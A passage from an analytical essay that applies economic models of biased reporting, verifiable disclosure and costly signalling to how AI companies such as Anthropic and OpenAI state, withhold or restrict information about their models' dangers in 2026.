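If a new law raises Larch's losses from $2 million to $10 million a point, λ becomes −4 and the bias becomes −2. Larch now rates a model with a danger of 50 as a 48, and readers who understand its position add 2. An honest company's model would look 2 points more dangerous than it is. If gains and losses were equal, the bias would be zero.

A share sale can push the bias the other way if investors pay more for a powerful model. A heavier penalty for false statements raises k, which shrinks the bias in either direction.

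Readers therefore need to update their discount when a company's circumstances change. If they kept subtracting 2 after the new law, they would hear 48 and believe 46, which is 4 points too low. Accepting Larch's figure of 48 would have left them only 2 points too low.

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 gives some evidence about the financial pressure on the company. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days before selling, and the co-founders and largest holders must wait up to 365. But existing holders can sell about 3.6 billion shares sooner, and employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. In Stein's model, people who plan to sell soon have more reason to care about today's share price, so the pressure should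 be stronger for many employees than for the founders.

Stein also argues that a company faces more pressure if it will need to sell new shares. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it received about $105 billion more from the share sale and a private placement. But it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Unless its revenue grows fast enough to cover them, it will have to raise more money from investors or lenders. Stein also cites takeovers as a source of pressure, but Anthropic faces less of it because its co-founders control 50.1% of the vote.

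These facts suggest how much Anthropic's decision-makers care about the share price, but not whether talking about danger raises it. If investors fear lawsuits more than they admire powerful models, concern for the share price would lead the company to understate danger.

On the day trading began, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. The promise alone is weak evidence that readers have no bias to correct for in Anthropic's statements, because a company under heavy pressure would have at least as much reason to make it. Readers can learn more from the dates when insiders are allowed to sell their shares.

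### When readers don't know the motive

Readers can correct for a company's bias only if they know what it is, which can be hard to tell, as with Anthropic's prospectus. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it contained little about risks to anyone except investors. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. These aims would bias its statements in opposite directions, and readers can't tell which mattered more.

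Fischer and Verrecchia worked out in 2000 how much information survives when readers are unsure of the sender's motive. Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, sets out their model in a series of lecture slides. It concerns managers who report earnings, but it can be adapted to Larch in four steps:

1. Suppose readers raise their estimate of the danger by β (beta) points for each extra point that Larch states. An extra point of exaggeration now earns Larch only βλ, so its bias falls from λ/k to βλ/k.
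2. Larch's statement is therefore x + βλ/k. Statements differ between companies partly because their models differ in danger and partly because their motives differ.
3. Let v be the variance of λ/k divided by the variance of x, where variance is a standard measure of how widely something is spread. If true danger contributes 1 unit of variance to the statements, motives contribute vβ². This assumes that companies' motives are unrelated to how dangerous their models are.
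4. Readers should give a statement a weight equal to the share of the variance that comes from true danger, which is 1/(1 + vβ²). But this weight is β itself, so β = 1/(1 + vβ²), or β(1 + vβ²) = 1.

The last step is exact if danger and motives both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, as they do in Fischer and Verrecchia's model. The equation has one solution for each value of v:

| v (spread of motives relative to danger) | β (weight readers give a statement) | Uncertainty about danger that remains |
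|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 61% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 80% |

Suppose the average model has a danger of 50, the average λ/k is 2, and v is 4. Readers give statements a weight of 0.5, so the average bias is 1 and the average statement is 51. Larch's model has a danger of 70 and its λ/k is average, so it states 71. Alder, an imaginary rival, has a model with a danger of 50 but is desperate for investors. Its λ/k is 42, so it exaggerates by 21 points and also states 71.

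Readers can't tell the two companies apart. They see a statement 20 points above average, count half of the difference as real, and estimate each model's danger at 60. Their estimates are right on average, but 10 points too low for Larch and 10 points too high for Alder. When readers are unsure of companies' motives, exaggeration can mislead them about individual companies even if they reason perfectly.

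When readers understand companies' motives better, they learn more from companies' statements, but companies may also exaggerate more. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) explains that investors react more strongly to managers' reports when they understand the managers' incentives, which increases the reward for inflating those reports. If readers knew that λ/k was 2 for every company, Larch would exaggerate by 2 points instead of 1, but readers would subtract the 2 points and learn the truth. The size of a company's exaggeration is therefore a poor guide to how well informed its readers are.

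Better outside evidence about the danger itself has the opposite effect and reduces exaggeration. Readers who already have good tests rely less on the company's statement, so the company gains less by inflating it. Both kinds of knowledge help readers.

Anthropic's listing may have changed both how strong its motives are and how well readers understand them. Selling shares gave the company a new reason to care what investors believe. But in its filing, the company also disclosed who can sell shares, when, and how much it has promised to spend. There are no published estimates of v for AI companies, so nobody knows which effect was larger.

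Nguyen's slides show that being able to slant reports benefits a manager on average only if the spread of possible motives is larger than the average motive. If everyone knows that Larch wants to exaggerate, being able to do so costs it $4 million and gains it nothing. Larch would then benefit from a reliable check that made exaggeration impossible, as long as readers knew about the check and stopped discounting its claims. It has more reason to resist such a check if readers can't tell whether it wants to overstate or understate.

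### Crowding into the top label

Most companies rate danger with a few labels, so they can't claim more than the highest one. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) studied scales that have a top. As before, each sender exaggerates because readers would otherwise think too little of it, but senders near the top have no higher claims left to make. In the equilibria Kartik focuses on, senders below a cutoff still make different claims, while those above it all make the highest one.

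Kartik gives equations for a simple case that shows how severe the crowding can be. Suppose danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and every company wants readers to believe a number 50 points above the truth. Let k now measure the cost of lying by some distance, relative to the cost of missing the desired belief by the same distance. Solving Kartik's equations gives these results:

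| Cost of lying (k) | Which companies claim the maximum of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | All of them |
| 1 | Those with a true danger above about 39 |
| 4 | Those with a true danger above about 81 |

When k is 1, a company with a true danger of 30 claims about 67, and readers correctly infer the 30. But companies with true dangers of 45 and 95 both claim 100. Readers can tell only that each danger is above 39, so their best estimate for both is about 70. The claims are therefore least informative about the most dangerous models.

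OpenAI's danger labels have become coarser. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* had four levels, from "low" to "critical". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* reduced them to two. A model is rated High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could introduce unprecedented ones.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, concedes that the lowest two levels had little practical use, because every decent model was already at least Medium and everyone had agreed that OpenAI could release Medium-risk models. But it argues that the old levels made models easier to compare, because a reader could place each one on a scale from 0 to 4. The labels had also become less informative as models improved, without any exaggeration.

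The top label could also become less informative. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. It said that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A later model that could do this ten times as fast would get the same label. By November, OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Readers who want to compare the two models will have to look at actions like this one, because the label doesn't distinguish between Critical models.

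One Critical designation doesn't show that companies are crowding into that label to impress people. The label also requires stronger safeguards, which cost money. If those costs outweigh the label's benefits, λ is negative and Kartik's result works in reverse, so companies crowd into the lowest label. Many models would then be labeled just below High, and their actual danger would range from nearly harmless to nearly High. Outsiders could check for either kind of crowding by comparing models' test scores with their labels. If models with the same label had very different scores, readers would need the scores as well.

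On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare models with a continuous number, and suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the logarithm of perplexity and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began solving open problems in mathematics. Two models rated Critical could have different scores, so readers could still tell them apart.

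But perplexity is only loosely related to danger. Pachocki acknowledged that companies use different test data and that letting a model reason step by step can make it more capable without changing its score. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that OpenAI measured perplexity on a fixed sample of its internal code, so outsiders can't directly compare the results with another company's. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, so models may eventually bunch together near the end of this scale too. Readers would learn more about differences between models from perplexity, but they might be less sure what those differences mean for safety.

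People Matters reports in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* that OpenAI's leaders have since proposed limits that rise as safeguards improve. Under the proposal, companies would have to show they are ready before passing each capability threshold. New thresholds above Critical would make the labels more informative, but only until most new models reached the highest one.

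### Where the discount goes wrong

Some readers don't discount at all, like many of the students in the Princeton experiment. Suppose a quarter of Larch's readers take its statement of 52 literally, while the rest subtract 2. The average reader then believes 50.5. The extra half point earns Larch $2 million, less than the $4 million it spends on exaggerating. But if more than half of its readers took the statement literally, exaggerating would earn Larch more than it costs, and Larch would no longer want it to end.

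Kartik and colleagues explain that a rule might require financial firms to separate their research from their investment banking to protect trusting investors, who don't correct for biased advice as careful investors can. An AI company could similarly stop the people who sell its shares or models from editing its danger assessments. This would help only if the assessors' own pay didn't depend on the share price.

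Companies may also not know how dangerous their models are. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported only preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI said it believed Astra met the threshold. A reader who assumed in August that OpenAI already knew the answer might have mistaken honest uncertainty for an attempt to hint that the model was powerful.

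Companies can have an incentive to exaggerate even when they are uncertain about the truth. In Stein's model, managers inflate the figure that shareholders see even though they don't know their company's true prospects. Larch could likewise add 2 points to its best estimate. Readers who knew its motives perfectly could then work out the estimate, but not the true danger. If errors in Larch's tests varied as much as true danger does, those readers should give its statement a weight of 0.5, the same as when v is 4 and the tests are perfect. Better tests would therefore make statements more informative even if companies' motives never changed.

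Readers may apply one discount to the whole industry. Suppose five companies each have a model with a danger level of 50. Four exaggerate by 2 points, and the fifth, Larch, doesn't exaggerate. Readers who know only the average bias subtract 1.6 from every statement, so they put the four exaggerators' models at 50.4 and Larch's at 48.4. They misjudge the honest company's model most because the other companies exaggerate.

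If one company were caught inventing a danger, readers might also distrust the others. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic warned investors of a similar risk, that a serious safety incident involving any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation. If readers began subtracting 3 points from every company's claims instead of 2, a company that exaggerated by the usual 2 would look 1 point less dangerous than it is. Exaggerating more to make up the difference wouldn't be profitable, because the company's best choice is still λ/k, however much readers subtract. With the original figures, the other company's lie would cost it $4 million.

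## Proof, silence and withheld products as signals

If readers discount a company's statements, the company can publish evidence that it couldn't have faked, or give up something that a company with a different model would keep.

### How silence can give a company away

Economists use the term verifiable disclosure for evidence that a company can withhold but can't fake. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a seller of boxed apples. The seller knows how many apples each box holds and can't lie about it, but he may stay silent or be vague. If he says a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty.

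The same reasoning applies to three imaginary AI companies. Larch's model is worth 10 to investors, Alder's is worth 6 and Rowan's is worth 2. Investors know these three values but not which company has which model. Each company has test results that prove how strong its model is and can publish them at no cost.

1. If all three companies stay silent, investors pay the average of 6 for each.
2. Larch publishes its results, because this raises its price from 6 to 10.
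3. Investors now know that a silent company's model is worth either 6 or 2, so they pay 4 for it.
4. Alder publishes, because this raises its price from 4 to 6.
5. Only Rowan is still silent, so investors know that its model is worth 2 and pay 2.

Economists call this process unravelling. It reveals everything, although no law forces anyone to publish and Rowan stays silent. Grossman found that even a monopolist with no repeat customers would disclose the whole truth. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any data about his product but can't misreport it. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable.

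Unravelling works only if laws against fraud are strong enough to keep sellers honest, as *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes. The disclosures must also be specific enough to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. An AI company's claim that its model is "potentially catastrophic" is hard to verify, like the doctor's claim, while a list of forty previously unknown flaws that the model found in a web browser is closer to the diamond's weight.

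### Why AI companies can stay silent

Investors treated Rowan's silence as bad news because they knew Rowan had test results. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about information that would change their company's share price but not its earnings. He argued that shareholders may not know whether the manager has such information.

Suppose there are six companies. Three have evidence that proves their models are worth 10, 6 and 2. The other three have no evidence, and their models are worth 6 on average. The companies that can prove a 10 or a 6 publish their evidence, but the one with the weak model stays silent, and investors can't tell it apart from the three with nothing to publish. They therefore pay each of the four silent companies the average value, (3 × 6 + 2) ÷ 4 = 5. The company hiding a bad result gains 3, and those without evidence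 lose 1 each on average. If nine out of ten companies had evidence, still split evenly among 10, 6 and 2, investors would pay a silent company only 3.

The public therefore needs to know which tests a company has run. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, outsiders couldn't safely assume the worst, because Google might have had no results to publish. Milgrom's sceptical buyer also has to notice when an individual result is missing. If Larch lists ten tests in advance and publishes seven results, readers will suspect that the other three were bad, but without the list the seven results would look complete.

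Forcing companies to publish all their test results could make matters worse if they can choose not to test. Investors would take silence to mean that a company had no results, and would pay it 6. A company that tested its model would be equally likely to have to publish a 10, a 6 or a 2, which also averages 6, so it would gain nothing from paying for tests. When disclosure is voluntary, silence earns 5, and a company that tests can hide a 2, so it is equally likely to get 10, 6 or 5. That averages 7, which is 2 more than an untested company gets. A disclosure rule therefore works better if it also requires the tests.

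Publishing can also be costly. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) calls information "proprietary" if releasing it would reduce a company's cash flows, for instance because rivals could use it. Robert Verrecchia had shown in 1983 that such costs can stop unravelling partway. If publishing costs each of the three companies 3, Larch still publishes and is left with 7. Alder would be left with 3, less than the 4 that investors pay when both Alder and Rowan are silent, so it does better by staying silent. Alder would publish if investors assumed that every silent company was as weak as Rowan, so that outcome is stable too. But investors can no longer be sure that a silent company is the weakest.

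When a company publishes evidence that its model is dangerous, it may harm other people. The best proof that a model can find unknown flaws is a list of those flaws, which criminals could use until someone fixes them. An honest company therefore has a good reason to withhold its best evidence, and a bluffing company can give the same reason.

Which of these explanations investors believe can affect a company's share price. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models share trading and finds that when disclosure is costly and investors know the manager is informed, the company's shares trade below their expected value. If investors are unsure whether the manager knows anything, the shares can trade above it. The paper also finds that more public information can lead managers to disclose more, contrary to the common view that it makes their disclosures unnecessary.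 If AI companies respond in the same way, independent test results could lead them to disclose more of their own.

Silence is even harder to interpret when a company has several audiences, because the worst case for an investor is a weak model and the worst case for a regulator is a dangerous one. Suppose half of all companies care mainly about investors and half mainly about regulators, and outsiders can't tell which are which. A model's level is equally likely to be 2, 6 or 10, with higher levels both stronger and more dangerous. The companies that care about investors hide a 2, and those that care about regulators hide a 10. A silent company is equally likely to be hiding either, so outsiders estimate its level at 6, the same as they would have guessed without the silence. Both kinds of company gain from hiding their level, because the estimate is better for them than the truth.

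A single company that faces both audiences may also prefer silence. In an earlier example, Larch earned more by staying vague than by telling the truth. Perfect evidence wouldn't change this, because Larch could keep it private.

### Guarantees in place of proof

Some qualities are too hard to prove at the time of sale. In Grossman's example, a buyer can't easily judge a car's workmanship, but anyone can tell when the car breaks down. A seller can therefore offer a warranty against breakdowns instead of proof of quality. In Grossman's model, buyers take anything less than a full warranty as a sign that the seller is trying to mislead them.

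An AI company could offer a similar guarantee about its safeguards. In the hospital example from the first section, releasing Larch's model added 0.18 successful attacks a year if its filter stopped 99% of criminals, and 1.8 if it stopped 90%. Suppose Larch promised to pay $10 million for every extra attack. The promise would cost it an average of $1.8 million a year with the better filter and $18 million with the worse one. If being believed were worth $5 million a year to Larch, it would make the promise only with the better filter.

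The guarantee would be harder to enforce than a car warranty. Victims would have to show that the attackers used Larch's model and would have failed without it. Grossman also assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, but the number of attacks depends partly on how many criminals try. A company with an excellent filter might refuse to offer the guarantee just because it expected a crime wave.

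### What makes a sacrifice informative

Larch's guarantee is informative because it would cost more for a company with a bad filter. The economist Michael Spence set out this condition in 1973, using education as his example. Suppose employers pay workers $50,000 more over their careers if they believe those workers are able. A degree costs an able worker $30,000 in fees and effort, and costs a less able worker, who finds studying harder, $70,000. Only able workers get the degree, so employers can rely on it as a sign of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. If the degree cost everyone $30,000, everyone would get one and employers would learn nothing from it.

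A signal can therefore separate two types if the reward for being believed is greater than the sacrifice the signal requires from the right type and less than the sacrifice it requires from the wrong type. The size of the sacrifice doesn't matter by itself. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* applies this condition to job applicants and entrepreneurs, whose applications were informative partly because good ones took knowledge and effort to write. Generative AI lets everybody write them with much less of both. Long safety reports could become less informative in the same way if AI can write convincing ones for companies that have done little testing.

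### Withholding a model from sale

Withholding a new model is poor evidence that the model is powerful. It fails Spence's condition for a credible signal, because a company gives up more revenue by withholding a strong model than a weak one. Suppose a strong model would earn its maker 10 and a weak one would earn 1, and being thought strong is worth 4 to either company because it raises the share price or attracts better staff. If withholding a model convinced people it was strong, the weak model's maker would gain 3 by doing so, while the strong model's maker would lose 6.

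| Company's model | Revenue lost by withholding it | Gain if people think it is strong | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Weak | 1 | 4 | +3 |

Withholding a model costs a company more if the model is strong. If investors took withholding as a sign of strength, only companies with weak models would withhold them, and investors would eventually learn to take it as a sign of weakness. A shorter delay wouldn't solve the problem. Withholding the model for a tenth of its useful life would cost the strong company 1 and the weak company 0.1, so both would do it to gain 4. A delay of any length would cost the weak company a tenth as much as the strong one, so the weak company would accept any delay that the strong one accepts.

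Withholding a model from general sale can be informative if the company lets partners test it. Suppose a company with a strong model would earn 10 from a normal release and 7 from a limited release to partners. The limited release loses it 3 in revenue, but partners confirm the model's strength, which is worth 4 in reputation, so the company comes out 1 ahead. A company with a weak model would earn 1 from a normal release and nothing from partners, who expose weak models 90% of the time. With a limited release, it would lose 1 in revenue for a 10% chance of gaining 4 in reputation, or 0.4 on average, so it does better by selling normally. But if partners exposed fewer than three-quarters of weak models, companies with weak models would start to copy the limited release.

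The information in this example comes from the partners' tests, so outsiders should ask whether the partners are free to publish bad results and whether they have a reason to praise the model. For example, a partner that advertises to customers that it has early access would look foolish if the model turned out to be ordinary.

A company can show that it is careful by withholding a model that everyone already knows is powerful. Suppose Larch and Alder each have a proven model, and releasing either one immediately would do harm valued at 5 to other people. Waiting three months would prevent that harm but cost the company 2.5 in revenue. Larch treats harm to others as seriously as its own losses, so it waits. Alder doesn't care about the harm, so it waits only if a reputation for being careful is worth more than 2.5. If that reputation is worth 1, Alder releases its model and the public can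 tell the two companies apart, but if it is worth 3, both companies wait and the public can't. Withholding is therefore weaker evidence of a company's motives when customers and governments reward companies for seeming careful.

### Rival explanations for a limited release

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to around forty companies in April 2026, seven years after OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 and released it in stages. Both companies cited danger, but a company might limit a release for other reasons, and some of these would mean it gives up much less than it appears to. The table assumes that a full release would appear to earn 10.

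| Explanation | What withholding costs the company | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere fear of harm | Up to 10 | It has a finished model and enough computers to sell it, but waits until it has added safeguards |
| Too few computers | 1, if the same computers already earn 9 running older models | It also rations its older models, and releases the new one when a data centre opens |
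| An unfinished product | Nothing | Partners report serious faults, and the version it later sells is quite different |
| High prices for a few buyers | 2, if forty partners pay 0.2 each | It chooses partners by what they will pay |
| A head start for defenders | The revenue lost during the delay | It chooses partners who maintain widely used software, and releases the model once they have fixed the flaws |

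People who cite forgone revenue as proof of sincerity assume that the company could have earned it. A company with no spare computers gives up little by withholding a new model, and one with an unfinished product gives up nothing. But neither explanation shows that a company's fears are insincere. A worried company may also be short of computers, and it then loses less revenue by acting on its fears.

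Outsiders could learn more from how a restriction ends than from how it begins. If a company releases its model the week a new data centre opens, with the same safeguards as before, it probably withheld the model because it lacked computing capacity. If it has spare capacity but waits for partners to fix their software, it is giving up revenue for the reason it stated.

### A model of the head start

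Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, worked out when giving defenders a head start would be worthwhile. In their model, an AI company first chooses whether to release a new AI system to attackers and defenders at once, give it first to the defenders, who maintain software, or keep it from both. The two sides then race over the same software flaws for 48 weekly rounds.

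Attackers need to find a flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Defenders need to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and send it out, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. Attackers can also study a released fix to work out what the flaw was. Each step has a fixed chance of succeeding in any week, and better AI raises that chance. A step with a 25% chance takes four weeks on average.

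Landolt and colleagues obtained these chances from a panel of five simulated experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which studied benchmark results and the AI systems' own system cards. The resulting averages for a single flaw, leaving out the time users take to install the fix, show why a head start helps:

| Attackers use | Defenders use | Average weeks to a working exploit | Average weeks to send out a fix |
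|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Giving Mythos Preview to both sides speeds up both, but it increases the attackers' lead from 1.5 weeks to 3.1. Giving it only to defenders puts them 1.5 weeks ahead. In the full model, the outcome depends on the gap between the two sides' AI systems. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, for example, attacks become more frequent and defenders' total losses barely change.

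The company's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a penalty for each week that it keeps the system from attackers. With two flaws to fix, its best choice for Mythos Preview was a 24-week head start for defenders. Compared with an immediate public release, this saved defenders 3.48 units, where one unit is the damage from one week's attack through a flaw that nobody has fixed. The delay reduced the company's payoff by 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 units. With only one flaw, the best head start was typically about 12 weeks. When Landolt and colleagues varied the panel's estimates at random, some head start was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials for each new AI system they studied.

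The length of the head start is much less certain than its value. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on what a delay costs an AI company, so they tried a range of costs and picked 0.05 for their main result. A higher cost shortens the best delay. They also assume that attackers can't get the new system early, but Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. And they leave out rival AI companies, one of which might release an equally strong system during the 24 weeks.

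Their model supports limited release as a policy, but it can't show that a company limited a release to protect defenders, because it assumes that the company cares about defenders' losses. If a company gave those losses less than about a third of the weight it gave its own revenue (1.2 ÷ 3.48), it would do better to release the system at once than to wait 24 weeks, though a shorter delay might still be better than none. The panel also relied partly on system cards, so a company that exaggerated its system's hacking skills could make a long delay look more useful than it was.

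In the model, a head start helps only if the people who receive the system can fix software that others depend on. Landolt and colleagues cite Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public could use the system. That fits the head-start explanation well, although Anthropic could also have had other reasons for the delay.

### Four ways to pay for credibility

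Withholding a product is only one way to send a costly signal. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of costly signal that governments and AI companies can send. They differ in when the sender takes the loss and whether the loss depends on what the sender does next.

| Kind of signal | When the company pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
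| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test every model |
| Sunk costs | Immediately, whatever it does later | Building a large testing facility |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Paying for continuing checks on its AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Immediately, but it can earn some of the money back | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

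CSET applied this scheme to two releases. OpenAI published a detailed system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks received it well. But CSET thought the card was less successful as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had led competitors to speed up or bypass their own safety reviews, and Google had created a "green lane" for faster releases. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

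CSET judged Anthropic more favourably. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similar product, and CSET classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost that made the company's commitment to safety more credible. Dario Amodei later said that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT, and held it back because "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race", as NDTV reports. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* also reports his view that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay.

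The delay was a weaker signal than the size of the sacrifice suggests, because few people outside the industry could have known in 2022 what Anthropic was holding back. A company with a mediocre chatbot could later claim that it, too, had held back a good one. Anthropic also made no binding commitment and could have released Claude at any time. Releasing it after a rival had released its own chatbot does fit Anthropic's stated reason for the delay, because waiting could no longer prevent a race. But a company with an unfinished product might also have rushed it out at that point.

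*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why sunk and instalment costs can fail as signals even when everyone sees them. The paper examines how the United States might convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive country would gain more than a peaceful one from being trusted, because it could then attack an unprepared opponent. It would therefore accept any fixed cost that a peaceful country would.

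AI companies could face the same problem. Suppose a company that regulators trust saves 6 because they inspect it less, and a careless company saves another 4 by cutting corners under the lighter inspection. The careful company would pay up to 6 for that trust and the careless one up to 10. If earning trust required the same expense from both, the careless company would pay it whenever the careful one would. An expensive testing facility could therefore show that a company highly values regulators' trust without showing that the company is careful.

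Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as money held in escrow. Suppose Larch puts a deposit of 5 in escrow and gets it back only if inspectors confirm that it kept its promise. Cutting corners would save 4 and lose 5, so even a careless company would behave well as long as the inspectors always caught cheating. If they caught it only half the time, the deposit would have to exceed 8. The deposit gives outsiders a reason to believe the promise, even though it doesn't reveal whether Larch is careful.

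A deposit that is large enough now may later become too small. If better models raised the savings from cutting corners to 20, Larch would gain by cutting corners and forfeiting its deposit of 5. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a signal stops being accurate because the people in charge change or come to want different things.

Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause shows how both problems can weaken a company's attempt to bind itself. Breaking the promise would do some damage to Anthropic's reputation, but keeping it meant giving up more as its models improved, and the company also changed its view of what it could do alone. Anthropic's leaders may have been sincere in 2023, but outsiders who relied on the promise needed to know how much breaking it would hurt the company three years later.

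Patell and Guest's most ambitious proposal, which they call a foreclosure guarantee, is to make it impossible for a company to break its promise. For example, a company might build a model that can't help design weapons, instead of promising to block such requests. But dangerous skills can emerge as a by-product of general ability, and developers can't yet reliably make models refuse. Outsiders would also have to confirm that the company had no stronger model in a data centre they didn't know about.

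## How rival companies respond

When a company says its new model is dangerous, rival AI companies can judge the claim better than almost any other outsider, because they build similar models, run similar tests and hire from the same small group of researchers. But they also compete for the same customers, so they have their own reasons to distort the truth.

### Dismissing, matching and speeding up

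A rival can dismiss the claim as exaggeration, match it by announcing a similar danger or adding similar restrictions, or speed up its own work. It can also combine these responses. For example, a company alarmed by Larch's progress might dismiss Larch's claim in public while telling its engineers to work faster.

A rival's dismissal is weak evidence that a company's claim of danger is false, because the rival gains from dismissing it whether or not it is true. Suppose Larch says its model is dangerous, and outsiders think there is a 50% chance that it is. Its rival Alder knows the truth, and would dismiss a true claim 70% of the time and a false one 90% of the time. If Alder dismisses the claim, outsiders should lower their estimate only to 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.45), or 44%.

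Outsiders learn more from Alder matching Larch's restrictions if doing so loses Alder sales. For example, Alder might restrict its own similar model 60% of the time when the danger was real and 20% when it wasn't. Outsiders who initially saw a 50% chance that the danger was real should then raise their estimate to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10), or 75%, if Alder restricts its model. But if restricted models became prestigious, Alder might restrict its model just as often in both cases, and outsiders would learn nothing.

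Speeding up suggests that Alder takes Larch's abilities seriously, since it would have little reason to hurry if it thought Larch was bluffing. It is weaker evidence that Alder thinks the model is dangerous, because Alder may think it is both powerful and safe. Outsiders also seldom learn that a company has sped up. Google's "green lane" for faster releases after the launch of ChatGPT is one of the few cases that became public.

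### OpenAI's response to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Sam Altman criticised Anthropic for restricting Claude Mythos Preview, although OpenAI had already started restricting its own cybersecurity models. Nine days later he announced that OpenAI would restrict another one.

On 5 February, two months before Mythos, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the same day and rated it High for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the rating a precaution and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

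Anthropic announced Mythos in early April. A week later, on 14 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse a program without its source code. OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was limiting this version to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers, and expanding its wider access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

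Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing a week later, on 21 April, according to CryptoRank's *Sam Altman Blasts Anthropic’s Mythos Model as Deceptive ‘Fear-Based Marketing’* (2026). He compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that he also accepted that some safety concerns were legitimate and that companies would have to release some very dangerous models differently. He said OpenAI would lean towards wider releases.

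On 30 April he announced that only approved users would get the next model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026). The preview began on 7 May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that the model was still open only to vetted users in late June.

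Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic let only about 40 organisations use Mythos, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with strict safeguards and reserved a version with looser ones for vetted defenders. Even those defenders couldn't use it to steal passwords or write malware. OpenAI therefore probably gave up much less revenue than Anthropic, which makes its restriction weaker evidence that it was worried.

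### Imitation or agreement?

In releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI may have copied a successful way of selling a model, or it may have agreed with Anthropic that such models were dangerous. The timing suggests imitation. Willison's *14th April 2026* (2026) describes the model as OpenAI's answer to Mythos. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) says that the move could look like "Anthropic envy", but that a safer way of releasing risky models is emerging.

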